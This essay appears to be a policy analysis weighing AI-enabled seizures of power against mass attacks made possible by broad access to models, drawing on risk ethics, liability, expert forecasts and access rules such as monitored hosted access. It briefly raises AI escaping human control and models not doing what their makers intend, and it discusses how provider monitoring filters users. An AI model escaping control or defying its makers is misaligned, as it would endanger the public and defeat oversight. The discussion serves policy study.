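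## Who bears the risk, and who decides to run it?

People without the best AI are still affected by how others use it. A patient who has never used a chatbot may miss an operation because a criminal used one to attack the hospital. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sorts people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide on it. A mountaineer has all three roles, but the patient is exposed to a risk that other people chose and gets no benefit from it.

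*Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* lists questions that go with this method, such as whether the people exposed get a fair share of the benefit, know the relevant facts and have a say. The table below applies similar questions to AI and adds who can leave and who pays if something goes wrong.

| | Narrow control | Broad hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
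| Who gains | The holders, and anyone they choose to help | Users, the provider and its investors | Users, and companies that sell chips or computing |
| Who decides | A few executives or officials | The provider, subject to government orders | The developer, once; after that, each user |
| Who is exposed | Anyone the holders could coerce, opponents first | Anyone a user could attack, and users who depend on the provider | Anyone a user could attack |
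| Who can leave | Almost nobody, if the holders control a state | Users can change provider; victims cannot leave | Users can change models; victims cannot leave |
| Who pays afterwards | Victims, and later taxpayers if the regime falls | The provider, if a court finds it liable; otherwise victims, insurers and taxpayers | Mostly victims, insurers and taxpayers |

Publishing a model's weights benefits its users because they can no longer lose access to it. People who do not use the model benefit only if someone else uses it to serve or defend them.

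### Who gets hurt

In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, which had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The program spread by itself, without targeting the NHS, to computers that lacked a security update Microsoft had issued two months earlier. It used a flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for its own hacking until someone leaked the agency's tool for exploiting it. Patients were put at risk first by a few people keeping the flaw secret and then by the leak, and they had no say in either.

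Such attacks can kill. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by the health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, examines ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. The study found that American hospitals treated 17 to 25% fewer patients in the first week of an attack. It estimated that between 2016 and 2021 the attacks killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

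Small organisations also suffer when criminals attack a larger one. In February 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for much of American medicine, left many doctors unpaid. In an informal survey by the American Medical Association, 55% of respondents said they had used their own money to keep their practices running.

Insurance covers only part of this risk. In the British government's 2024 survey, 62% of medium-sized businesses had some cover against cyberattacks, compared with 34% of charities. Since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has also required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, when victims would need help most. All these figures predate this autumn's AI-assisted attacks, so they show who tends to suffer but not how much AI has added to the harm.

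Poorer countries would probably fare worst in a pandemic. By the end of 2021, a year after vaccination against Covid began, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while most people in rich countries had. These countries would also benefit less from an open-weight model if few of their people could afford to run it.

People who never use AI can also lose political influence because of it. Timcke (2025) argues in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding* that if a few companies take most of the profits, their owners can outbid everyone else for influence over politicians and the media. He offers no measurements to support this. He also thinks open-source models could make the market more competitive.

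Under narrow control, political opponents and minorities are most at risk. A government that wants obedience has no reason to harm everyone equally, and China and Iran used their systems to single out protesters, Uyghurs and unveiled women. People who support the government may even feel safer. Broad access does not remove this danger, since a racist with a downloaded model can also choose his victims, though he lacks a government's power to send the police after them.

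If nobody can remove a regime, most of its subjects will eventually be people born after it took power, and after 80 years nearly all of them would be. They could not have opposed its rise or left the country beforehand, and they will never have known the institutions it replaced.

### A bargain that suits every user

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a company releases a model worth $500 a year to each of its million users, or $500 million in all. The release also creates a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people across the world, which is an average of 100 deaths a year. At $10 million a life, roughly the value US agencies use when deciding how much to spend on safety, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, or $1,000 per user, which is twice the benefit.

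Yet no user has a selfish reason to refuse it. If all 8.2 billion people are equally likely to be victims, each user has about a 1 in 82 million chance of dying in such an attack in a given year. At the same value of a life, that risk costs each user about 12 cents, and the user gets $500 in return. The million users together bear about $122,000 of the $1 billion, and everyone else bears the rest.

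Appealing to users' consciences would not help much either. Most users would never attack anyone, so their own use adds nothing to the danger. The company creates the danger by offering the model to people without being able to tell which of them would use it for an attack.

A regulator who considered only the risk to each person might approve the release. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) reports that the usual proposals for when a risk of death becomes a concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. A risk of 1 in 82 million is far below both, but it applies to everyone alive.

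Experience would not settle the matter quickly, because the chance of at least one attack in a century is only about 9.5%. The users would probably enjoy 100 years of benefits and conclude that the release had been safe. Hansson makes a related objection to relying on averages. If seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will actually survive each year, because there are many accidents. A single rare catastrophe has no such large number of cases to average over, so someone could reject the release even if the average were slightly in its favour, or think $1 billion poorly describes a danger that will most likely never materialise.

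The release would do more good than harm if the yearly chance were below 0.05%. The case for it would also be stronger if people who never used the model benefited, for example through cheaper medicines.

The same arithmetic can count against narrow control. Suppose that 100 insiders each gain $5 million a year by keeping a model to themselves, and that doing so creates a 0.1% chance each year that they will seize a country of 100 million people and make each resident $10,000 worse off. Together the insiders gain $500 million and the expected loss is $1 billion, as before, but they would bear none of the loss because they would be running the country. If their subjects lost $10,000 every year and could not remove them for 50 years, the expected loss would be 50 times as large, and much of it would fall on people not yet born.

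### At another's mercy

These sums count only harm that might actually happen. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that domination wrongs people even when no harm follows. A dominant party could interfere at will, for example by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do any of these. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit gives the example of an employer who could dismiss a worker for speaking about politics but chooses to allow it. The worker speaks only with the employer's permission and is to that extent unfree.

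Pettit is most concerned with basic liberties, such as speaking, moving home and associating with others. In his view, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear the other's power to interfere, or to defer because of it. He calls this the eyeball test. It does not require complete safety, and laws, social norms or the prospect of disgrace can all help people pass it.

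A common objection is that this is only a complicated way of saying that people want to be safe from interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the usual reply. A slave can become safer if his master grows kinder or if he learns to humour the master better, but he still has a master. Similarly, an AI company with unmatched power could make the public safer by hiring more honourable staff, but its domination would end only if someone outside the company could stop it.

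This does not rule out every kind of narrow control. The encyclopedia repeats Pettit's example of Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he does so on her instructions, so he does not dominate her. A public laboratory that answered to courts and voters might hold a dangerous model on similar terms. Foreigners would still be at its mercy, like the people of the encyclopedia's colony, whom an empire mostly leaves alone but who have no say in whether that continues.

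The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the more serious wrong is being someone's inferior. According to Pettit, Kolodny holds that this requires the stronger party to use or welcome its power, or the weaker party to submit to it. On that view, a company that regretted its power and never used it might wrong nobody, and people who had never heard of its secret model could hardly feel inferior to it. Pettit replies that people can be dominated without knowing it and only find out later. Pettit's account fits secret AI better, because the people most threatened by a hidden model often know the least about it.

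### Do a million strangers dominate you?

With broad access, many people could each do harm, probably to victims they will never meet. Simpson (2017) challenges Pettit with a similar case in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, arguing that a people strong enough to resist its government must also be strong enough to dominate any one citizen. If so, arming the public against tyranny only replaces domination by the government with domination by the public.

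In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. None of the many people living nearby could overpower her alone, but any two could do it together. Even if two of them want to, they cannot attack her as a team until each knows what the other wants and they have some plan for meeting. Until then, they might become a threat, but they do not have power over her. By contrast, when a Black customer enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, every white customer knows the others would help throw him out. They dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee.

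This reply works for weapons that take many willing people to use, such as Orwell's muskets, but not for a weapon that one person can use alone or with AI agents instead of accomplices. Simpson's problem then returns in a more dangerous form, because a weapon that lets citizens resist a tyrant would also let each of them kill thousands of others.

Even so, most users of a dangerous model would not dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, which requires an agent to have power now and be aware of it. A person who has downloaded a model but would still need a laboratory and months of work to carry out an attack has only the potential to gain that power. That potential is worrying in proportion to how likely the person is to gain the power, but it does not put anyone at their mercy today. If a future model let users carry out the attack in an evening, those who knew they could do so could then dominate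 others.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person dominates others just by being in a position to attack them. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, thinks an armed robber in a park threatens everyone there but dominates nobody if the police would arrest him and the courts would punish him, because society does not support his power. Pettit thinks such a robber can dominate his victim for as long as the opportunity lasts. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, go further than Pettit and argue that a reckless driver dominates the people he endangers, even if they are his equals and could endanger him in return.

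Gädeke's distinction seems the most useful here. Where the law works, a million strangers with dangerous AI mainly threaten people's lives, and counting deaths captures most of what is wrong. Where violence is endemic because nobody enforces the law, she expects domination to be widespread, and people would have to please their nearest armed neighbour. An attacker who kills himself and a million others is a difficult case for her view, since no court could punish him, but he would still have gained no lasting position of power over anyone.

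In such a world, a person could pass the eyeball test by looking any one stranger in the eye without fear, since each is almost certainly harmless, and still have good reason to fear strangers as a whole. Someone who judged AI only by domination would therefore underestimate the danger of mass attacks, while someone who counted only deaths would see nothing wrong with a benevolent company that nobody could challenge.

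### When may anyone impose a risk?

If people had an absolute right not to be put at risk, nobody could drive. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to avoid this problem: the right could apply only above some level of risk, or other considerations could override it.

Requiring everyone's permission does not work either. Hansson points out that anyone could then forbid a neighbour to drive or to heat a house with coal. With AI, one objector could stop a company from publishing a model, and another could stop it from keeping the model to itself. Philosophers have tried asking what people would agree to under fair conditions, but the answer depends on how cautious those people are assumed to be. Some would accept a small chance of catastrophe for large benefits, and others would refuse almost regardless of the benefits.

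Adding up harms and benefits has the opposite fault, because it ignores who gets which. Hansson imagines a factory that enriches Sweden as a whole while the people living nearby breathe its pollution. In another of his examples, gas is leaking at a chemical plant. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying, or about ten expected deaths. Sending in the repairman means fewer expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to do it because it would be unfair to the repairman. A society might similarly refuse to create an authority that would make everyone a little safer from a pandemic but was likely to persecute a minority.

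Hansson's own rule is that exposing people to a risk is acceptable only as part of a social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving usually meets this condition, because the people it endangers also travel by road and rely on ambulances. Maheshwari and Nyholm add that the system must not involve domination. They discuss Chandler, Arizona, where residents slashed the tyres of experimental self-driving cars in 2018. One resident complained that nobody had asked whether the family "wanted to be part of [their] beta test". The companies had moved their tests to Arizona partly because its rules were lax, and residents had no formal say in the decision.

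Compensation can make a risk fairer, though it comes too late for anyone who is killed. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025), Endörfer treats it as a compromise for activities that benefit society too much to ban. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply in effect that money alone leaves people as dependent as before, so those at risk also need some say in the decision.

### Withholding a model and releasing one

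A company that withholds a dangerous model protects the public from what others might do with it, but keeps the decision and most of the benefit for itself. To satisfy Hansson's rule, it would have to use the model to benefit the people it excludes, for instance by repairing software they rely on, as Anthropic does with its approved partners. That would not satisfy Maheshwari and Nyholm, because the protection would last only as long as the company wanted it to. Outsiders would also need a way to find out what the company has and to overrule it.

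Withholding a model can also harm people. If the model could have found a treatment for a disease, patients who die without it are victims of a decision they may never hear about. They are harder to count than the victims of an attack, and no company has to answer for their deaths.

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up its power over users and lets outsiders study the danger. But the few people who decide to release it are deciding for everyone, much as the car companies did in Arizona. Under Hansson's rule, the company would have to show that people who never use the model can also expect to be better off. That is plausible for a model that writes ordinary software, since better and cheaper services reach many people. It is very hard to believe that a model that could help a novice design a pandemic would meet this test, particularly for people who live far from a good hospital.

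A company that keeps its model secret can still publish it later if the objections to secrecy prove stronger, but a company that has published its model can never withdraw it. This is a good reason to wait when the danger is unclear, unless the people holding the model could use the delay to put themselves beyond challenge. Their decision would then be just as hard to reverse.

### Why liability fails at both ends

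In theory, the law could correct the users' bargain by making whoever causes a catastrophe pay for it. A company would then count other people's losses as its own. But what it can expect to pay is only

*chance of the catastrophe × chance that a court finds the company liable × the damage or the company's assets, whichever is smaller.*

The attack in the earlier example would do $1 trillion of damage, and a developer worth $10 million could pay only 0.001% of that. If more careful testing halved the yearly chance of the attack, from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would save the world an expected $500 million a year. Even if courts always found the developer liable, its own expected payments would fall by only $5,000 a year, so it would lose money on any testing that cost more than that.

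Larger companies have more to lose, but still not enough to cover the damage. Even Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in May, could not have paid $1 trillion by selling itself, and its value would collapse after such an attack. The victims might live in a hundred countries, and they might have to prove which model the attacker used, who had modified it, and whether the attacker could have managed without it. This is hardest to prove for open-weight models, because there may be no record of how anyone used them.

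Attackers can rarely pay for the harm they cause. Aum Shinrikyo was a rich cult, but after its sarin attack it went bankrupt and could not fully compensate its victims. In 2008 Japan's parliament passed a law to pay the victims from public money. An attacker who expects to die has even less reason to care about a lawsuit.

Liability works best when the harm is moderate and the culprit is easy to find and has money. A provider of hosted models often fits this description because it keeps records, has paying customers and could have blocked the harmful request. Liability is therefore likely to put the most pressure on developers who can still control what they offer, and less on a small developer who gives a model away and has no assets to lose.

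By contrast, a person who seizes a state may have plenty of money but can control the courts. Punishment deters plotters only if they expect to fail, and better AI would make more of them confident of success. General Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in a 1973 coup, and in 1978 his government granted an amnesty for most crimes committed since then. British police arrested him in London in 1998, eight years after he left the presidency, but he died in 2006 without a conviction. By then Chile's elected governments had been paying pensions to the families of people his regime had killed, using taxes that the survivors also paid.

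## Which danger is greater?

Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup or used AI to kill a great many people, so any estimate of how likely these events are is a judgement. Besides likelihood, the two dangers may differ in how much harm they would do, whether people could recover, and how much warning people would have.

### How likely is each?

Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher who works on AI-enabled coups, estimated their likelihood in the Future of Life Institute podcast *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). He guessed that the risk of one in the next 30 years was "10% or something". He was thinking of the United States, and would have said about 2% without AI. His reasons were that AI was improving quickly, and that the country had little interest in regulating AI companies and was doing a poor job of restraining its president. His figure was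 an informed guess rather than a calculation, and he gave no number when the interviewer asked about the next five years.

The most careful estimates of the danger from widely available AI concern epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%. That median rose to 1.5% when the institute asked the experts to assume that an AI model could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

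Experts have also erred by overestimating what beginners can do with AI. While Active Site was running its laboratory trial with beginners, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27% of the beginners with AI would complete the core tasks, but about 5% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%. After the respondents saw the result, their median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had disagreed widely about that risk, with the middle half of their original estimates running from 0.005% to 1%.

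*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, models attacks by one person using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of similar events. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report estimates that this would cause 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic of this kind. Active Site found no sign that mid-2025 models had so large an effect, so the estimate describes a possible future.

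These figures measure different risks, so converting them to the same period doesn't make them directly comparable. A constant yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 9% over 30 years, close to Davidson's 10%, and a yearly risk of 1.5% adds up to 36%. But Davidson was estimating the chance that one country loses its democracy, while the institute's follow-up survey covered outbreaks anywhere in the world, with or without AI, and included accidents. The influenza of 1977, which may have come from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, would probably count. The epidemic figures also leave out cyberattacks.

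All these estimates are for the world as people expected it to be, with some mixture of narrow control and broad access. Choosing between the two depends on how much each danger would change if access became wider or narrower, and none of the figures for coups shows that.

### Surveys that cover both dangers

Asking the same people about both dangers avoids some of these difficulties. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share thought so about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

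The tie is less informative than it looks, since the researchers could not tell whether a scenario concerned respondents because it was likely or because it would be terrible. They also mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was worded. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because its respondents had not seen any of the models that have since caused alarm.

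*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and let them name their greatest worry in their own words. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, while 3.9% named the concentration of power. These figures don't clearly rank the two dangers, because someone who says "misuse" may mean misuse by a terrorist or by a police chief. One answer quoted as an example of malicious use complains about "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations", and two of those three are already powerful. The same ambiguity appears in *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of claims. Eight speakers blamed human misuse, and the harms in their chain include surveillance as well as weapons.

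A later survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), compares the two dangers more directly. It questioned 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025, and between rounds they saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own answers. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. If governments and companies took no new measures, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (margin of error 15 to 28%) and 18% for the centralisation of power (12 to 25%). These ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be the reverse. With cost-effective measures, the estimates fell to 12% and 11%.

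These percentages are much higher than those for epidemics, partly because the survey counted as a catastrophe not only more than a million deaths but also more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to democracy or privacy. The power centralisation category included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and the weapons category included autonomous weapons belonging to states. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are also probably more worried than their peers, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Although the survey is poor evidence for either percentage, it is decent evidence that specialists regard the two dangers as similar in size.

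For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in May and June 2026. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that two more of the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040, joining China and Russia, and a 5% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. These forecasts are imperfect measures of the two dangers, because democracies can fail without AI's help, and AI that escapes human control could cause such a catastrophe without any terrorist's involvement.

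### Killings by governments and by terrorists

Historically, governments appear to have killed far more people than terrorists have. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments deliberately killed about 169 million unarmed people between 1900 and 1987, or 1.9 million a year. He called this *democide*. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database records fewer than 500,000 deaths from terrorism between 1970 and 2020, including those of attackers, or about 10,000 a year. On these figures, governments killed nearly 200 times as many people a year as terrorists did.

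Other scholars have challenged Rummel's numbers. He did little archival work and mostly collected other writers' estimates, then chose a figure between the lowest and the highest. He attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin's rule, while many historians who have since used the Soviet archives estimate less than half that. In 2004 the historian Tomislav Dulić argued that Rummel's figure for communist Yugoslavia was far too high because Rummel had trusted unreliable sources. The total also depends on what counts as killing. Rummel later decided that Mao was responsible for 38 million deaths in China's famine and added them to his count, along with about 50 million deaths under colonial rule. These additions brought his total for the century to roughly 262 million.

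Even if the original total were three times too high, governments would have killed over 60 times as many people a year as terrorists did. States have clearly been much deadlier, but it is less clear what this implies about AI, because the totals partly reflect who had the means to kill. Governments had armies, camps and control of the food supply, while terrorists had guns and explosives. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill far more than the 14 people who died in its Tokyo attack. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people in about two years. If AI ever let a small group release a disease that deadly, one attack would kill about 100 times as many people as half a century of terrorism did.

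The record can also exaggerate the danger of a seizure of power. More than 200 coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, and very few led to mass murder. The Soviet Union, communist China and Nazi Germany account for about 70% of Rummel's original death toll. A typical coup would therefore do far less harm than an average based on the worst regimes suggests. But AI might give an ordinary dictator more power over his subjects than most of those regimes had.

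Rummel concluded that governments kill more when nothing checks their power. The colonial deaths complicate this, since some of the empires answered to voters at home. But they did not answer to the people they ruled, just as a country that controls the best AI does not answer to foreigners.

Deaths are a poor measure of the harm a seizure of power would do to survivors. They might lose the right to speak, to leave or to choose who governs them, and there is no agreed way to weigh those losses against deaths. Davidson thinks the harm would depend heavily on who took over. He thinks rule by ten people would still be very bad, but better than rule by one, because the ten would hold different opinions and have to compromise.

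### Recovery and warning

Societies usually recover from disasters that leave most people alive. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the fourteenth century, yet towns, courts and trade survived, and the population grew back over the following centuries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates disasters of this kind from three irreversible outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation could never rebuild, and the permanent loss of people's influence over their future. A mass attack would have to be extraordinarily destructive to cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, but people could lose their influence gradually, without any disaster.

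Dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, lost a war or lost the support of people he needed. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could let a small group watch and control a population without millions of willing functionaries, and so keep power, perhaps permanently. AI might also keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after his death. Nobody knows whether such a regime could last, since it would still face foreign rivals and quarrels over the succession. But even a small chance of permanence matters. If 95% of seizures of power lasted 20 years and 5% lasted 1,000 years, the average would be 69 years, and the 5% would account for 50 of them.

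A seizure of power might give more warning than an attack. Davidson would watch for a growing gap between the best AI company and its rivals, for armies and governments replacing people with AI, and for secrecy about military uses. These signs could be visible for years, although each has an innocent explanation. Someone preparing a virus with a downloaded model might give no sign until people fell ill.

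Smaller attacks can serve as a warning of larger ones, because a government that survives them can change the rules. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 70% of the foreign policy experts in the survey thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. A failed coup could also trigger change, but a successful one removes the people who would have made it. Learning from small attacks is least likely with contagious diseases, because the first successful attack could also be the worst.

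### How many users would tip the balance?

A simple model shows which of these uncertainties matter most. Let *q* be the yearly chance that someone seizes power under narrow control. Broad access leaves a share *r* of that chance in place, so it removes (1 − *r*) × *q*. In exchange, it gives N users the means to cause a catastrophe, each with a yearly chance *p* of doing so. As long as the total is small, this adds a risk of about N × *p*. If a seizure of power and a catastrophe are equally bad, broad access is the worse arrangement when

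*N > (1 − r) × q ÷ p.*

If *q* is 0.5%, *r* is 0.6 and *p* is one in ten million, broad access removes a risk of 0.2% a year, and 20,000 users are enough to add it back. If a seizure of power is ten times as bad as a catastrophe, the threshold rises to 200,000 users. The value of *q* is similar to Davidson's 10% over 30 years, which works out at about 0.35% a year. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

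| Assumption changed | Number of users above which broad access is worse |
|---|---|
| None | 20,000 |
| A seizure is 100 times as bad as a catastrophe | 2 million |
| *q* is 5% | 200,000 |
| *r* is 0.9 | 5,000 |
| *r* is 1 | None needed: one user is too many |
| *p* is one in a billion | 2 million |
| *p* is one in a trillion | 2 billion |

The most uncertain input is *p*, since reasonable guesses differ by a factor of thousands or more. If the two harms are equal, *p* would have to be below one in 500 billion for broad access to be the lesser danger with a service that has a billion users. This applies only to a model that could really help cause a catastrophe. Most uses of AI don't involve that ability, and *p* is practically zero for a model that only writes letters.

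The relative weight of the two harms can also change the answer. Saeri and colleagues put authoritarian lock-in on the same level of their scale as a million deaths, then said it might be closer to 100 million. Using the higher figure would raise the threshold from 20,000 users to 2 million.

Supporters and critics of open models disagree most about *r*. It is low if many holders of AI can keep one another in check, but close to 1 if the few keep a large advantage in compute. It is also close to 1 if a president seizes power with an obedient robot army, because access to a better chatbot would do little to stop the army. *r* therefore has to be estimated separately for a blackmailer, a company and a head of state.

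The epidemic forecasts allow a rough check that doesn't require guessing *p*. In one of the Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios, AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and the median expert's estimate of the yearly epidemic risk rises from 0.3% to 1.25%. If broad access causes all of that increase, it adds 0.95 percentage points of epidemic risk and removes only 0.2 points of the risk of a seizure of power, so it is worse unless a seizure of power is about five times as bad as such an epidemic. The estimate fell to 0.4% when the experts assumed that developers keep the weights private and strengthen their safeguards, and that companies selling DNA must screen their customers and orders. Under those conditions, broad access adds only 0.1 points and is safer even if the two harms are equal. The answer therefore depends on the kind of access as well as the number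 of users.

The model assumes that when only a few hold advanced AI, they never cause a catastrophe by accident and nobody steals it from them. It also leaves out the benefits of wide use, such as better medicines.

Broad access could also make a seizure of power more likely. In February 1933 a Dutch communist, apparently acting alone, set fire to the German parliament building. The next day Hitler's government used the fire to suspend civil liberties. A mass attack with AI could give a leader a much better excuse, and frightened citizens might welcome what followed. If this effect made *r* 1.2, broad access would add 0.1 percentage points a year to the risk of a seizure, on top of the risk from its users.

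Both dangers can also grow together as AI improves. If *q* and *p* each become ten times as large, the threshold stays at 20,000 users, because the formula depends on their ratio. But the total risk at that threshold rises from 0.5% to 5% a year under either arrangement. Knowing which arrangement is safer is therefore not enough to tell how dangerous either one is.

### Why informed people rank them differently

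In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei called authoritarian governments with superior AI his "primary concern". He fears that such a government could gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people more deeply than ever before. He called attacks by users a secondary concern, along with models that do not do what their makers intend.

Amodei's ranking depends on an American lead being much safer than a Chinese one. Davidson's 10% estimate casts doubt on this because it is for a coup in the United States. People who agree that concentrated power is the greater danger can therefore still disagree about whether an American lead reduces or increases that danger.

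Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also considers concentration the greater danger, but he worries about companies. Yann LeCun shares that worry. In October 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he accused the heads of rival companies of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. He wrote on X that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe. Meta was giving its own models away at the time and had a commercial interest in being allowed to continue.

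LeCun's position has two premises. The first is that people will come to get most of their information through AI, so whoever owns the models will influence what everyone reads and believes. This could happen even if AI were no good at making weapons, and the episodes with Grok's political answers make it plausible. The second is that language models give attackers little help, which amounts to a very low *p*. That was easier to believe in 2023 than it is after a year of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The evidence is more mixed in biology, where models now match top virologists on tests but had not given beginners a virologist's skills by mid-2025.

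Forethought says that the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration as the world's second most important problem. Forethought also says its own research was one of the main influences on that ranking, so the ranking largely repeats Davidson's argument rather than adding a separate opinion.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis leads to the opposite priority, but only if someone discovers a sufficiently cheap and destructive technology. In that case *p* might be one in a million or more, and 2,000 users would be too many even if the end of civilisation were no worse than a coup. His ranking therefore depends on whether such a technology is possible, which nobody knows. It also depends on trusting whoever does the policing, and critics who expect that authority to become a tyranny are in effect assuming a higher *q*.

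People also disagree about who will have the technology. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey that Brandt and Segal describe, 46% of the experts expected only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. Few chose anything in between. Someone who expects only a few developers has good reason to worry about what they will do, while someone who expects dozens may think that wide access is coming anyway and that the urgent task is to survive it.

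Some people reject the choice altogether. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), the academic computer scientists Asawa and Gonzalez accept both fears as legitimate and argue that the quarrel over which is worse has kept people from looking for ways to reduce both. In their view, only the leading companies know enough to judge how dangerous their models are, and those companies would profit from rules that shut out competitors. Even if the companies are honest, outsiders cannot verify it. They also argue that open models are not enough by themselves, because weak open models do not make power less concentrated and developers cannot enforce safeguards on strong ones. They want independent institutions with enough money and computing power to study the most advanced AI on the public's behalf.

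Asawa and Gonzalez's argument is strongest against people who treat unrestricted release and control by a handful of private companies as the only options. The epidemic forecasts support it, since experts thought safeguards and screening could remove most of the added risk while leaving many people with access. But the institutions that Asawa and Gonzalez want don't exist yet, and a company that finishes a dangerous model next month will have to decide who may use it without them.

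## Which access rules reduce both dangers?

A rule about who may use advanced AI can reduce one danger while increasing the other. Bostrom's surveillance scheme would stop lone attackers but give an aspiring dictator most of what he needed. Publishing the weights of every model would do roughly the reverse, making it harder for a few to dominate but easier for individuals to attack. A proposal therefore has to limit both misuse by many users and domination by a few holders. It also matters who makes decisions about access and who can overrule them.

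### Hosted access with monitoring

*Structured access* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane, proposes a middle way between publishing a model and keeping it private. Developers would offer it as a hosted service, with technical limits and terms of use to prevent copying, modification and dangerous uses. Most leading AI companies now sell their models in roughly this way.

Monitoring can make broad access much safer. In the last section's model, broad access became the greater danger at 20,000 users. If the provider stops 99 of every 100 attackers, that threshold rises to 2 million. But attackers are so rare that even an accurate filter will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 of a service's billion users are planning a catastrophe, and a filter flags 99% of them along with one innocent user in a thousand. It flags about a million people, of whom 99 are attackers. The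 provider cannot investigate a million people, and if it blocks them all it will turn away many defenders, as Anthropic's models did with Hugging Face.

Checking who people are before giving them the most dangerous abilities makes the search easier. If only 100,000 people have applied to use a model's advanced virology functions, the same filter flags about 100 innocent people, and staff can look into each case. Illegal resellers can still defeat these checks, and an attacker who can download a comparable open-weight model can avoid them.

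Hosted access protects less well against domination. The provider can withdraw the service, and monitoring gives it a record of users' requests that a government could demand. A legal limit on how long it keeps those records, and an outside body to hear appeals from people it cuts off, would reduce this power without helping attackers much. Outside researchers also need deeper access than customers have. A developer can let them study a model's internal workings without letting them take a copy of the weights, but unless the law requires such access, the developer chooses which researchers get it.

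### Defenders first, and time to prepare

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends *differential access* to AI with cyber capabilities, which means giving defenders access earlier or to a stronger form. Developers would promote access to low-risk capabilities, vet the users of riskier ones and refuse access to the riskiest by default, while still giving defenders priority. Project Glasswing takes a similar approach.

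This approach fails when the list omits people who need help or includes defenders who are also attackers. The NSA is both, so giving it an early lead might reduce crime but also give the US government more power over people who cannot vote in its elections. Publishing the criteria for joining would help, as would letting hospital associations or other governments nominate members. Setting an end date for the privilege would keep the lead from becoming permanent.

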